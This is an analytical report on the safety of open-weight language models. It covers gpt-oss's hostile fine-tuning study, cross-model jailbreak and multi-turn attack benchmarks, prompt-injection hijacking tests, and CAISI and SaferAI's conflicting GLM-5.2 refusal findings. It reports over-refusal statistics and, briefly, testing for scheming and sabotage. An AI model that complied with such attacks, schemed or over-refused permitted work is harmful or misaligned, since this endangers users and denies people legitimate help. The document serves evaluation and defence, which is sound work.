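METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's response on thresholds. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes this judgement through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR considers the recommendation only partly addressed.

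o3, the model that gpt-oss had to stay below, was itself close to the threshold. According to METR, o3 had exceeded expert baselines on three of four earlier biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that no other test provided the same safety signal. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have exceeded the expert baseline on every remaining test in that earlier set.

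A second test, TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for the study, supports the same judgement, since o3 and gpt-oss both scored below its baseline. But the baseline of 36.4% is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts, or roughly the score of the third-best. If the 52 questions in the comparison are a random sample of laboratory problems, a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636 / 52)). The result is evidence that the models were weaker than good experts, but it can't show precisely where they stood relative to a threshold.

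### Whether someone else could do better

OpenAI's argument starts from the claim that no likely attacker would do better than its own researchers, which is hard to verify. The researchers list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training dataset was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill, they gave the model only basic tools, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

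The researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, and none raised the results by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more. They estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

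A shortfall would matter more in biology than in hacking. In hacking, OpenAI considered even o3 well below the High threshold, so a somewhat better attacker would probably still not have reached it. In biology, o3 was near the threshold and the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 in SecureBio's tests, so a modest improvement in method could have changed the conclusion.

The study also assumes a particular kind of attacker. METR notes that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrained the model extensively for legitimate work and then published the new weights. People can also keep trying for years after OpenAI's study, applying later training methods and better tools to the same downloaded file.

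### Two ways to recover from a mistake

OpenAI could undo its flawed April 2025 update to GPT-4o for everyone with one decision, because people used the model through the company's servers.

It has no such remedy for gpt-oss. Withdrawing a model can make it much harder to obtain, as Casper and colleagues note, but people can keep using and sharing the copies they have. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release, according to Özcan and colleagues.

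The difference affects how much harm a wrong judgement does. Suppose a flaw does the same amount of harm each day in a closed model and an open-weight one. If the developer withdraws the closed model after ten days, but people go on using copies of the open-weight model for three years, the open-weight model does about 110 times as much harm. These figures are invented, and the ratio would be smaller if users soon moved on to newer models, but the example shows why a developer might want a wider safety margin before releasing weights.

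In effect, OpenAI applied a stricter rule to gpt-oss than to ChatGPT Agent. It released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 even though it treated that model as High in biology, because it could keep the model behind its own safeguards. For gpt-oss, it wanted evidence that even a version modified for misuse would stay below High. It would not be able to correct its judgement of that risk after releasing the model.

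### Whether filtering the training data helps

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker less if the model never learned dangerous material. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related datasets.

To check whether halving the biology data had worked, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which is about equally capable in general but was trained without the same reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains, though they also saw a possible benefit, since an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing biology text.

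Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but the experiment was a fairly weak test of filtering. Half the dataset remained, and two models from the same company can differ in many other ways. Developers also rarely disclose how much they filtered, which makes results from different models hard to compare.

Filtering has worked better in other experiments. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can produce more durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain. It seems to work less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. One multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Hacking may be harder to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

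Filtering also can't keep a model from using dangerous material that someone gives it, and no current safeguard against that reliably survives tampering. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found that even tests designed to measure durability can easily make safeguards look stronger than they are, so claims that a safeguard is durable need particular care.

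### A later test by Thinking Machines

As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release. The clearest later example is Inkling, which Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Casper and colleagues' survey came out too early to cover Inkling or the other major releases of mid-2026, so other developers may have run similar tests since.

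Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out Inkling's worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA reports that the evaluations included versions with refusals suppressed. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete.

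Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling much as OpenAI had justified its own release, concluding that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But it did not think comparing dangerous capabilities was enough, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

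In its July 2026 account, the company also treats filtering training data to reduce dangerous knowledge as unproven, calling it an active area of research. In the meantime, it favours widening access in stages, arguing that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve.

An open-weight release can also add risk by helping other developers build stronger models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Comparing test scores at the time of release doesn't measure that contribution.

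## Openness, size, age or developer: studies of many models at once

Large comparisons often find that open-weight models behave less safely as a group than proprietary ones. Openness itself could be responsible. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can't enforce filters on open-weight models and that users can remove their safeguards, as described earlier, and adds that attackers can use the weights to design better attacks. But most comparisons test unmodified models with attacks that don't use the weights, so of these three factors, only the missing filters could lower the scores. The two groups also differ in size, age and developers' priorities, much as the models in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation differed in country as well as openness.

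### A simulated robot in a hospital room

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 26 proprietary and 46 open-weight models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The model received one harmful instruction at a time and had to either refuse or reply with a plan of action. The 270 instructions were plain requests without jailbreaks, 30 in each of nine categories, including delaying an emergency response, violating a patient's privacy and tampering with medical devices.

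GPT-5.4 then judged each response against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. A response counted as a violation if the judge found that it breached at least one principle, however slight the harm. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the proprietary models and 72.8% for the open-weight ones.

| Model family | Weights | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Proprietary | 13.5% |
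| Gemini | Proprietary | 28.0% |
| GPT | Proprietary | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Open | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Open | 64.4% |
| Llama | Open | 80.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main exception among the proprietary models. Its January 2024 version had a violation rate of 93.3%, about as high as the rates of the worst open-weight models, which suggests that a model's age matters.

Safer models did not generally refuse more harmless instructions. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and violations across the 72 models. On average, models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, but some cautious proprietary models refused far more, including Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%).

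The violation rates are uncertain because GPT models wrote most of the instructions, checked that they were unethical and judged the answers. The researchers themselves checked only 45 responses. Some instructions also resemble ordinary clinical orders, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine, and whether these are harmful depends on who gives them and why. These problems affect the absolute rates more than the gap between the groups, which is very large.

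### How size or age could produce the gap

Open-weight and proprietary models can differ as groups even if openness has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every large model has a violation rate of 20% and every small model a rate of 70%, whether or not its weights are public.

| | Large models (20% each) | Small models (70% each) | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 8 | 2 | 30% |
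| Open-weight | 2 | 8 | 60% |

The open-weight group looks twice as dangerous only because it contains more small models. The same would happen with old and new models in place of small and large ones.

Age is unlikely to explain the whole gap in Nakao and Takemoto's results. Newer models had lower violation rates in both groups, but the trend lines are roughly parallel, and the proprietary line is lower throughout. Proprietary models therefore tended to do better than open-weight models of the same age.

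Size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Larger open-weight models were generally safer, whereas the 2023 study of open-weight models had found larger base models easier to mislead. To separate size from age, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 of the open-weight models. It predicts a violation rate of 69.2% for an average model. The predicted rate falls by 10.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and by 13.0 points for each standard deviation later in release date.

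The predicted rate would have to fall by 45.5 points to reach the proprietary median of 23.7%. It falls by 23.5 points for a model that is one standard deviation larger and newer than average, so a model would have to be roughly 1.9 standard deviations larger and newer to reach that median. Few models in the sample can be that large and that new, and the trend may not continue that far. But if the proprietary models are mostly very large, size and age together could account for much of the gap.

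The regression can't test this because it includes no proprietary models, whose developers don't publish model sizes. The study shows that the gap exists but doesn't adjust it for size. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the wider point that developers of closed models generally disclose too little for reliable comparison, and advises against choosing a closed model over an open-weight one on reported performance alone.

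The choice of models also affects the result. The open-weight group includes 14 medical adaptations of other models, many built on Llama, so one weak base model can count several times. The group doesn't include gpt-oss or any models from Moonshot or Z.ai. A hospital choosing among the strongest open-weight models of 2026 can't assume that the 72.8% median applies to those models.

### What medical training changed

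The medical adaptations allow a cleaner comparison because each has the same size and architecture as the general model it came from. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 such pairs and found that the medical versions averaged 3.4 percentage points fewer violations. However, only seven of the 14 improved, the number expected by chance.

The average hides differences between developers. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Further training after a model's original release can therefore raise or lower its violation rate, even when its size doesn't change. This matters to hospitals because privacy rules may prevent them from sending patient data to an outside service, leaving them dependent on models they can run themselves.

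Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, but their average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma model also refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless as a hospital assistant.

### Comparing models from the same developer

If developers' priorities explain the gap, it should shrink when the open-weight and proprietary models come from the same company. In the hospital test, a gap remained between Google's open-weight Gemma models, which averaged 64.4%, and its proprietary Gemini models, which averaged 28.0%. But this comparison doesn't control for the models' size or purpose. Gemma is Google's family of smaller models, one of them with only a billion parameters, and its results varied widely.

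*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, offers a similar comparison for OpenAI. Direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70.0% of the time, and indirect attacks, usually agent hijacking, succeeded 32.8% of the time. The model was substantially less safe than GPT-5.2 and every other proprietary model tested. The paper presents this as evidence of a persistent gap between open-weight and proprietary models in general, but one model is weak evidence for that. gpt-oss-120b is also older than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI designed it to be small enough to fit on a single processor.

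*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gives a different answer for programming. The researchers gave 32 models from seven developers coding tasks that didn't mention security. They then ran ordinary tests and an attack on each program to measure how often the code worked but was insecure. An earlier study using the same method found that this problem was shrinking in GPT and Claude, which are proprietary, but not in Llama, the only open-weight family it tested. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three generations each of five other open-weight families, and all five improved significantly.

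Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models are proprietary, and all the open-weight flagships fell between them. The earlier result evidently applied to Llama, not to open-weight models in general.

Size had a clearer effect than openness. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared a developer's flagship with its smaller model 22 times. Nine differences were statistically significant, and the smaller model was less secure in eight. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as the much larger V4 Pro, but the share of its programs that worked but were insecure was 5.9 percentage points higher.

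The study measures accidental security flaws rather than willingness to help with harm, so it doesn't contradict the one on hospital robots. It also includes only two proprietary developers and no Claude models. On one type of flaw, the failure to check digital signatures properly, only the proprietary families improved. But on most types, the differences between developers didn't match the split between open-weight and proprietary models.

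### Cisco's tests of long conversations

The differences among open-weight developers are especially large when an attacker can keep talking to the model. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each of eight open-weight models 1,024 single prompts, then held conversations of about five to ten turns in which an automated attacker adapted to the model's replies. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published success rates.

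| Model | Single prompts | Long conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |

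Chang and colleagues say that attacks in long conversations succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks, a slightly wider range than the table shows. Testing only single prompts would therefore have missed most of the risk. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tied for the best result on single prompts, but Phi-4 did noticeably worse in long conversations.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco attribute the spread mainly to developers' priorities. Meta tells companies that they are responsible for adapting Llama's safety to their own use, and Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI put more emphasis on safety in their technical reports. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the developers' own documents and didn't test it.

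Age can't explain all of the differences between the models' results, since DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b both came out in August 2025 and had very different results. Size may also explain the best result, which came from the Gemma model with only a billion parameters. A model that small may fail to give harmful help because it loses track of the conversation. On single prompts it did worse than four of the other models. Chang and colleagues leave comparisons of different sizes within one family to future research.

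The study's results also depend on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both conducted the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. A stronger model might have succeeded more often as the attacker and reached different verdicts as the judge. As with the R1 test, Cisco had a commercial interest in the findings.

The main limitation of the 2025 study was that it included no proprietary models, so an attack success rate of 80% or 90% could have reflected a weakness of open-weight models or of language models in general. Cisco partly filled this gap six months later with *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 proprietary models and found success rates of 7.89% to 88.30% in long conversations and 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts.

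The two ranges overlap a great deal. Attacks in conversation succeeded 73.35% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 88.30% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, which would put both among the weaker open-weight models. But the median success rate was much lower for the proprietary models (16%) than for the eight open-weight ones (67%). The two studies used different prompts and attacks, and most of the proprietary models were newer, so the difference between these medians doesn't measure the effect of openness.

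The pattern also doesn't hold for Amazon's three closed Nova models, which were harder to attack in conversation than with single prompts. Attacks on Nova Lite had a success rate 34.74 percentage points lower in conversation. Cybersecurity Dive nonetheless quotes the researchers as saying that the pattern in open models "holds in closed ones".

Turning reasoning on lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in conversation from 88.30% to 43.47%, a difference as large as the gap between many pairs of models. Nakao and Takemoto had otherwise turned reasoning off for every model except the Gemini Pro ones, where Google doesn't let users turn it off. Their results may therefore differ from what users get with reasoning on, and the Gemini Pro models may have had an advantage.

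### Near ties on public benchmarks

Some comparisons find hardly any difference between open-weight and proprietary models, at least on well-known tests. One is *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), which compared Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL with four proprietary models on text safety. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Test | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Doubao 1.8 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
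|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (refusals) | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 60.7 |
| StrongREJECT (refusals) | 96.7 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 58.3 |
| Bias Benchmark for QA | 45.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| Average of five benchmarks | 80.2 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 82.1 | 66.6 |
| Answers to 30 kinds of jailbreak | 33.4 | 54.3 | 41.2 | 31.4 | 46.4 |

Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 on both refusal benchmarks. Its lower average is almost entirely due to the bias test. Without that test, it would average 89.0, compared with 90.0 for GPT-5.2 and 85.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

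Qwen3-VL's poor bias score may partly reflect how Ma and colleagues chose the questions. For three of the five benchmarks, including the bias one, they tested questions on another Qwen model and removed the easy ones. If Qwen models share weaknesses, the remaining questions would be unusually hard for Qwen3-VL. But Alibaba's Qwen3Guard judged the answers in the four benchmarks other than bias, which could have favoured a model from the same company.

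The models differed more clearly on jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues applied 30 attacks to each of 100 harmful requests, and 54.3% of GPT-5.2's answers were safe, compared with 33.4% of Qwen3-VL's. Even GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 attacks on only 6% of the requests. Doubao, a proprietary model from ByteDance, did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL, so these results don't split cleanly between open and proprietary models either.

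### How saturated tests hide differences

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, which makes them hard to tell apart. In an invented example, a test contains 95 easy harmful requests and five hard ones. Two models refuse all the easy requests, but one refuses four of the hard ones and the other refuses only one. Their overall scores are close, at 99% and 96%, but they score 80% and 20% on the hard requests, which a determined attacker will look for.

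*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) warns that saturated benchmarks, where scores are near the ceiling, often fail to distinguish models in ways that matter in use. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.

Saturation adds to the problem that developers can prepare for public tests. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one version of Qwen3Guard, a filter model, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. This gap is also a reason for caution about Ma and colleagues' results, although they used Qwen3Guard to judge answers rather than prompts.

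Newly written prompts had a similar but smaller effect on chatbots. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) rewrote a 2024 safety benchmark and scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on the old and new English prompts. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49. The seven open-weight models, counting Mistral Large, lost 0.11 on average. Five of the proprietary models lost only 0.02, and the other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores on both versions.

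Those perfect scores don't measure the models themselves, because the companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached them. Among the remaining models, the scores of open-weight and proprietary models overlapped. Across all four languages tested, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.64 and Qwen3-235B 0.60, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.57 for GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5 was well ahead at 0.89. Naphade didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters would have blocked.

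### A near tie that disappeared under attack

The sharpest contrast between fixed and adaptive tests comes from *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which compares those three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud commissioned the study from Superagent and published it in July. As a cloud provider, Ubicloud stands to gain if companies feel able to run open-weight models themselves, and the study suggests building custom guardrails for such models as a next step.

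Superagent first ran established benchmarks for refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection (the kind of attack used in agent hijacking), data protection and factual accuracy. It then had an AI agent, powered by GLM-5.2, invent new attacks and change its approach when they failed. Higher scores mean a safer model.

| Model | Public benchmarks | Adaptive attacks | Attack ideas that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
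| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

On public benchmarks, Kimi and Nemotron were within 1.4 points of Claude. Under adaptive attack, Kimi was 32 points behind Claude and Nemotron was 40 points behind. Both results could be correct, because the public benchmarks left little room for the models' scores to differ. In one of them, three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of the requests.

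The adaptive scores are rough. Each model faced only about 12 attack ideas per subject, so one more successful attack could move a subject's score by about eight points. The agent also chose different attacks for each model, and another run would produce different ones. Superagent says the scores indicate direction and magnitude rather than a precise ranking. But Claude's lead is large enough that a few more or fewer successful attacks wouldn't reverse it.

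The second test changed the scoring as well as the attacks. It counted a failure if harmful or secret material appeared in the model's written reasoning, even when the final answer was safe, whereas the public benchmarks scored only the answer. Many of the open-weight models' failures occurred only in the reasoning. This scoring would favor providers that show less of their models' reasoning, and a company that hides the reasoning from users would face less risk than the scores suggest.

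Small size and age are unlikely explanations here. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, far more than most of the open-weight models in the hospital study, and all three open-weight models are recent. Superagent suspects that Claude did better mostly because Anthropic surrounds it with extra safeguards, while the open-weight models ran with little added protection, but it didn't measure this. Its scoring excluded prompts that a provider blocked before they reached the model, so input filters can't explain the gap. Output filters or better safety training still could. Testers could distinguish between them by running the same attacks on Claude without Anthropic's safeguards, or by putting equivalent safeguards around the open-weight models.

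## GLM-5.2: two assessments that seem to disagree

In July 2026 CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had refused most of the malicious hacking requests in its test. The non-profit SaferAI found that the same model refused none of its offensive hacking tasks. Both findings are probably correct, because the two tests used different kinds of request. Whether GLM-5.2 refuses seems to depend less on the task than on whether the user states a harmful purpose.

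### The model

Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later under the permissive MIT licence. The model handles only text. It has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), so the download is about 25 times the size of the larger gpt-oss model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models and third among all available models on Artificial Analysis's general index.

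CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights came out. It judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, about level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at hacking. The lag behind proprietary models on hacking was therefore about four months, at the short end of the range in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

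Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But in CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, agent hijacking or refusals, so outside tests are the only evidence on those subjects.

### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and no added filter, as a company hosting the model for itself might. It chose a quantized (compressed) version because Z.ai seems to use that one for its own service. To check whether compression had harmed the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics. Those scores measure ability, so they don't show whether compression affected the model's refusals.

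The closed models in the safeguard and hijacking tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. They ran with the safeguards the public gets, including any filters for particular subjects. GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, ran without filters.

These tests therefore compared closed services, including their filters, with model weights alone. That comparison is realistic for a company choosing between a subscription and its own servers, but the filters may account for part of any difference.

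### Thirty requests with a stated bad purpose

For its main test of whether models refuse to help with hacking, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests. They covered planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), sabotage, and getting past common defences. Many hacking tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. That made refusing the right response each time and avoided marking a model down for answering a harmless question.

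GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model. CAISI also counted how many of the expected keywords each answer contained, since a model can respond to a jailbreak without giving useful information. Even the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

In CAISI's test the previous September, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. That test used different requests and jailbreaks, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, GLM-5.2 doesn't fit well with the claim that Chinese open-weight models as a class have weak safeguards, and CAISI thought it might be more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese models it had evaluated.

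The reported compliance rate counts only answers that the grading models judged "fully compliant", so it leaves out partial help. The sample is also small, at 30 requests. If a model's true refusal rate were 80%, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

### Ten exploits and no refusals

CAISI also gave the models ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test built on real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It works as an agent, using tools, for up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it.

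GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks, but ten is too few to prove it never would. A model that refused 26% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of ten (0.74¹⁰). All ten tasks also involved the same piece of software, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of attack. But chance is unlikely to explain such a sharp contrast with the 30 requests.

A model that never refuses a request may still fail to carry it out. CAISI tested capability separately, scoring models on how far they got in exploiting 41 V8 flaws, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also tested a self-hosted copy, found the model strongest on short,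 well-defined tasks, including three that required a multi-step exploit.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards turned off to reduce refusals, but with their trained-in safeguards still active. These versions got further with the exploits than GLM-5.2 did, so those remaining safeguards evidently didn't stop them from doing a good deal of the same work.

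If so, much of a closed service's protection against exploit development may come from the filters around the model. Without those filters, GLM-5.2's American rivals might comply with requests to build exploits as readily as it does. The finding that GLM-5.2 never refused would then reflect how people can run the model as well as how it was trained. This is an inference from success rates, since CAISI measured refusals only on the public versions.

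### Biology questions

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions from a private set more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models did. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

The biology test measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident, detailed but wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure, although it might be useless to someone trying to cause harm. The test also didn't include harmless questions, so it can't show how much of the American models' caution was over-refusal.

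### Resistance to hijacking

GLM-5.2's best results came in the hijacking tests. CAISI placed each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in one of the three. The attacker had one of four goals, which makes 12 combinations of goal and hiding place.

For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on a set of practice scenarios, picked the one that worked best against the model, and measured its success on new scenarios. If CAISI had picked and measured attacks on the same scenarios, some would have ranked first through luck, and the reported success rates would have been too high.

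None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Because developers can prepare for public attacks, CAISI also used an automated system that generated attacks for each model and refined them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

The second test is more informative, but it covered only one attacker goal and one hiding place, with five runs per model. CAISI concludes, with appropriate caution, that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. The model was tested without a filter, so its robustness comes from the weights, and a company that installs it unmodified should get the same benefit.

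### SaferAI's assessment

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through the public API on risk areas from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, whose results could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

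SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because of the model's refusals. These refusals make the contrast in safeguards very clear but weaken the comparison of ability. CAISI had avoided this problem by testing closed models with their filters turned off, which an ordinary API customer can't do.

The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI as concluding that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A somewhat weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses to help most attackers. This argument is sound but incomplete, because how much more dangerous the weaker model is depends on how many people have a use for its help, which neither assessment measured.

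### How one model can refuse most requests and none

| Assessment | Type of task | Framing | Access to GLM-5.2 | Compared with | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 hacking requests, one message each | Malicious purpose stated | Weights on CAISI's servers, no filter | Closed US services; Chinese open-weight models | Refused most |
| CAISI | 10 exploits, up to 300 messages each | Technical task, no overtly malicious purpose | The same | The same | Refused none |
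| CAISI | Biology questions | Sensitive subject matter | The same | The same | Answered more than US models, less than other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI | Offensive hacking benchmark | Offensive technical tasks | Public API | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Biology tasks | Dual-use | Public API | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Refused none |

CAISI got the same result as SaferAI when it gave GLM-5.2 technical hacking work without an openly criminal purpose (second and fourth rows). The apparent contradiction comes from comparing SaferAI's tasks with the 30 overt requests in the first row.

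The different ways CAISI and SaferAI accessed the model are unlikely to explain their apparent disagreement. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results from its own, especially on safeguards. But a hosted service can add filters that a bare model lacks, so tests through an API would probably produce more refusals, and SaferAI found none. A host's hidden instructions could in principle make a model more compliant, but that explanation isn't needed here, because CAISI's exploit tasks also produced no refusals without an API.

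The biology results look harder to reconcile, since GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's test but was more reserved than other Chinese models in CAISI's. However, CAISI chose its questions for being sensitive, while many dual-use tasks resemble ordinary laboratory work. A model that reacts to alarming subject matter would respond differently to the two tests.

A model's overall refusal rate depends on the mix of requests in the test. If a share *w* of the requests state a malicious purpose, and the model refuses a fraction *a* of those requests and *b* of the rest, its overall rate is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 90% of the requests that state a malicious purpose and none of the others would have an overall rate of 0.9*w*.

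| Overt requests | Technical tasks | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 90% |
| 30 | 10 | 68% |
| 10 | 30 | 23% |
| 0 | 40 | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, so the overall rate reflects the tester's choice of questions as much as the model.

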